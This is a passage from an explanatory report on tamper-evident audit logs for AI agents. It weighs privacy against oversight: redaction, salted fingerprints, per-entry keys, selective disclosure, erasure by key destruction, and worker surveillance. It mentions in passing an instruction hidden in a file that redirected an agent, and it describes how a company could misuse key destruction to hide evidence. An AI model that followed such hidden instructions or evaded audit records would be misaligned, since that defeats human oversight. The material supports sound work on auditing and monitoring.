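| NIST AI 300-1 | Draft guidance | Voluntary, and omits whole systems |
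| Singapore companion report | Expert advice | Voluntary |

A contract can make any of the voluntary documents binding. For example, a customer could require its supplier to keep tamper-evident logs for three years, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### A full log is another copy of the private data

Suppose build.py had printed the first hundred rows of customers.csv. A harness that stores full output would have copied those rows into the log and sent them to the model's provider in the next prompt. Passwords and access keys also end up in logs when an agent passes them to a tool as arguments. Anyone who steals such a log gets private data and perhaps the means to steal more. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are themselves a target and need their own protection.

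The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, a principle called minimisation, and to keep it no longer than necessary. These limits conflict with the aims of an auditor who wants everything recorded. People can also demand erasure in some circumstances, but a company can refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

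The AI Act leaves these rules in place. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for planning how long to keep logs. But Article 12 does not require the full text of prompts, so a company would struggle to use the Act to justify storing every prompt. The company would have to explain why it needs them for its own purpose.

### Removing data before it enters the log

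The simplest protection is redaction, which removes private data before the harness writes the entry. Software can recognize many card numbers and access keys by their format and replace them with a label such as "[card number]". The harness should do this before it calculates the entry's fingerprint, because a later redaction would look like tampering.

Passwords and access keys rarely belong in a log. An auditor needs to know which credential the agent used, and an identifier is enough to show that.

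Automatic redaction misses some data, especially in ordinary sentences such as "My neighbour at number 12 has cancer", which contains nothing with a recognizable format. Redaction can also remove evidence. If the software had replaced press@example.net with "[email address]" in every record of tx-23, an auditor could not have known that the email went outside the firm.

### Why a plain fingerprint may reveal the data

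Another option is to log a fingerprint of the private data and keep the data elsewhere, as Sharif's Agent Audit Trail format does with a tool's arguments. But anyone can calculate the fingerprints of likely values and look for a match.

A fingerprint alone gives a mobile number or date of birth almost no protection, because a determined thief can calculate the fingerprint of every possible value and look for a match. A British mobile number begins with 07 and has nine more digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million fingerprints a second could try them all in under two minutes. Dates of birth are much easier, since a century contains only about 36,500 days.

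The remedy is to add a long random number before hashing. If r is the random number and x the private value, the log contains:

```
f = H(r || x)
```

If r is 128 random bits, a thief who does not know r would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 values of it for every guess at the phone number. The company stores r with the private value, outside the log. To prove later what it logged, the company discloses both, and the reader recalculates f.

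Each value needs a new r. If the company reused r, a reader who learned it from one disclosure could start guessing all the other values.

### One key per entry

If the log holds only fingerprints, the company still needs somewhere safe to store the content. It can encrypt each entry's content with a different random key and keep the keys in a separate store. A thief then needs both the log and the key store to read the content, and an auditor who receives the key to one entry can read only that entry.

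The keys take up little space. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need about 117 megabytes of 32-byte keys a year. Losing the keys is a more serious problem than storing them, because the company would lose the content for good, so it has to back them up.

Encryption also hides only the content of a log entry. If the time, tool name, user and recipient remain readable so that people can search the log, a reader could still learn that an employee asked an agent to email a clinic at 2 a.m.

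### Disclosing only some entries or fields

A Merkle proof lets the company disclose a single log entry to a customer who wants to check one action, without revealing everyone else's data.

The same idea works for the fields within an entry. The harness hashes each field with its own random number and puts only the results in the log. For tx-23, they might be:

```
recipient     f1 = H(r1 || press@example.net)
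subject       f2 = H(r2 || subject line)
attachment    f3 = H(r3 || attachment's fingerprint)
approver      f4 = H(r4 || user:alvarez)
```

To show where the email went, the firm discloses the address and r1. The client recalculates f1 and finds it in the log, but learns nothing about the subject line or the approver. The client must also check that f1 belongs to an entry covered by a checkpoint it trusts, because otherwise the firm could have invented the entry that day.

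Selective disclosure lets a company choose favourable evidence. It might reveal ten emails that had grants and withhold an eleventh that did not. The client can use the number of entries in a checkpoint to work out how many remain hidden, but not what they contain. The parties should therefore agree beforehand which entries and fields the company must disclose. The company could then use Crosby and Wallach's marked trees to prove that a set of results, such as all external emails, includes every entry with the relevant mark.

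### Erasing content while the chain still verifies

Erasure seems incompatible with a hash chain, since deleting an entry breaks it. The chain can survive if it covers only a fingerprint of the encrypted content. For entry i, let m_i be the readable part, c_i the encrypted content and d_i the fingerprint of c_i. The chain is then:

```
d_i = H(c_i)
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i || d_i)
```

Suppose a support agent's log has three entries (with invented, shortened fingerprints), and the second contains an email about a customer's illness:

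```
     readable part          key    d_i     h_i
1    09:14  read_ticket     k1     a7f0    3b92
2    09:15  send_email      k2     58cd    e14f
3    09:17  close_ticket    k3     0d6b    76a8
```

The company has already given an auditor a checkpoint ending in 76a8. The customer now asks for erasure, and the company has no reason to refuse. It takes three steps:

1. It destroys every copy of k2, so nobody can decrypt the email.
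2. It deletes c_2, the encrypted email itself, but keeps d_2.
3. It adds a fourth entry recording that it erased the content of entry 2, when and why, without naming the customer.

The auditor can still check the original entries:

```
H(3b92 || 09:15 send_email || 58cd)      = e14f    matches
H(e14f || 09:17 close_ticket || 0d6b)    = 76a8    matches
```

The auditor can run the check without k2 or the email. It shows that the agent sent an email at 09:15 and that nobody has since changed the readable parts or the order of the entries. The auditor can no longer learn what the email contained. Nor can the auditor test a guess at the text against d_2, because d_2 also depends on the destroyed key.

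The third step lets an auditor tell a recorded erasure from an unexplained loss. The new entry also changes the end of the chain, so the company needs a new checkpoint.

The keys have to be independent of one another. In Schneier and Kelsey's method, a trusted machine can calculate every entry's encryption key from one starting secret, so it could recalculate any key that was destroyed. If the key store's backups last 30 days, somebody could also recover k2 from them for up to 30 days after its deletion.

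One entry may also concern several people. If the agent had printed a hundred customers' records, destroying the key to meet one customer's request would erase all hundred. The harness could encrypt each person's data separately, but the company would then need an index of where each person appears, and that index would be personal data too.

### Does destroying the key count as erasure?

This question is legally unsettled, partly because the GDPR does not define erasure. A company could argue that data nobody can decrypt no longer relates to an identifiable person. Whether somebody is identifiable under the GDPR depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use, and breaking modern encryption is not one of them.

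The counterargument is that the encrypted data still exists. Somebody may have copied the key, and better code-breaking may one day make the key unnecessary. Deleting the encrypted content as well, as in the example, answers most of this objection. The company can't do that if it has published the content somewhere permanent, such as a public blockchain. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this problem by publishing only 32-byte results for whole batches.

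Even then, the readable part and the fingerprint remain. An entry that reads "09:15 send_email" doesn't identify anyone by itself, but the company might connect it to the customer through the support ticket. A regulator could therefore treat the remaining entry as personal data and ask why the company needs it. The mail service, the model's provider or an independent recorder may also still have other copies of the email, which destroying k2 doesn't affect.

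A dishonest company could also abuse key destruction. In the build.py case, it could destroy the key to the entry with the developer's request, cite privacy, and present a chain that still passes every check. The customer would know that content was missing but could not recover it. To prevent this, a contract could require a second party to hold a copy of the keys, or to agree before the company destroys one. The company would also have to suspend deletion once a dispute began. The GDPR's exception for legal claims may allow it to keep the data needed for the dispute.

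### The people being watched

An agent's log also records what the person using the agent does. It can show when a developer started work, which questions they asked and how often they needed help. Employees may ask an agent about an illness, a disagreement over pay or their rights under a contract. If they expect a manager to read the log, they may stop asking, or switch to a private agent whose actions the company cannot record.

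Some evidence that helps an auditor is equally useful for surveillance. For example, a manager could use the log to rank employees by how quickly they approve requests, which might encourage them to approve requests without reading them.

The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. These duties don't give workers a veto, and they don't cover agents that are not high-risk. The GDPR still applies to those agents' logs if they contain personal data, and national employment law may add further limits.

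Supporters of audit trails can reply that most checks need much less than a full transcript:

| Question | Sufficient record | What the log can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve this email? | Recipient, attachment's fingerprint, grant, and a pseudonym for the approver | The email's text and the chat |
| Did the agent contact only permitted servers? | Server addresses, times and the policy version | The data sent |
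| Did this exact file leave the company? | Fingerprints of the files sent, and their destinations | The files themselves |
| Why did the agent run this command? | The full input to the model | Very little |

This reply works well for the first three questions. Zhao's auditor, for instance, could decide whether the March emails complied with P-7 without reading them. The reply fails for the last question, because a narrow record would contain neither the developer's request nor any instruction hidden in a file. Bengio and colleagues advise logging reasoning and rejected plans, which would help with such cases but is the part of their advice that is hardest to reconcile with minimisation.

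A company can keep two records. The narrow one would hold actions, approvals and cryptographic fingerprints, last for years and be open to auditors. The full one would hold prompts and outputs under separate keys and last for weeks or months, unless an incident or a legal duty required longer. Anyone opening an entry in the full record would have to state a reason and get a second person's agreement. Each access would be logged in the narrow record, so employees could find out who had read their conversations.
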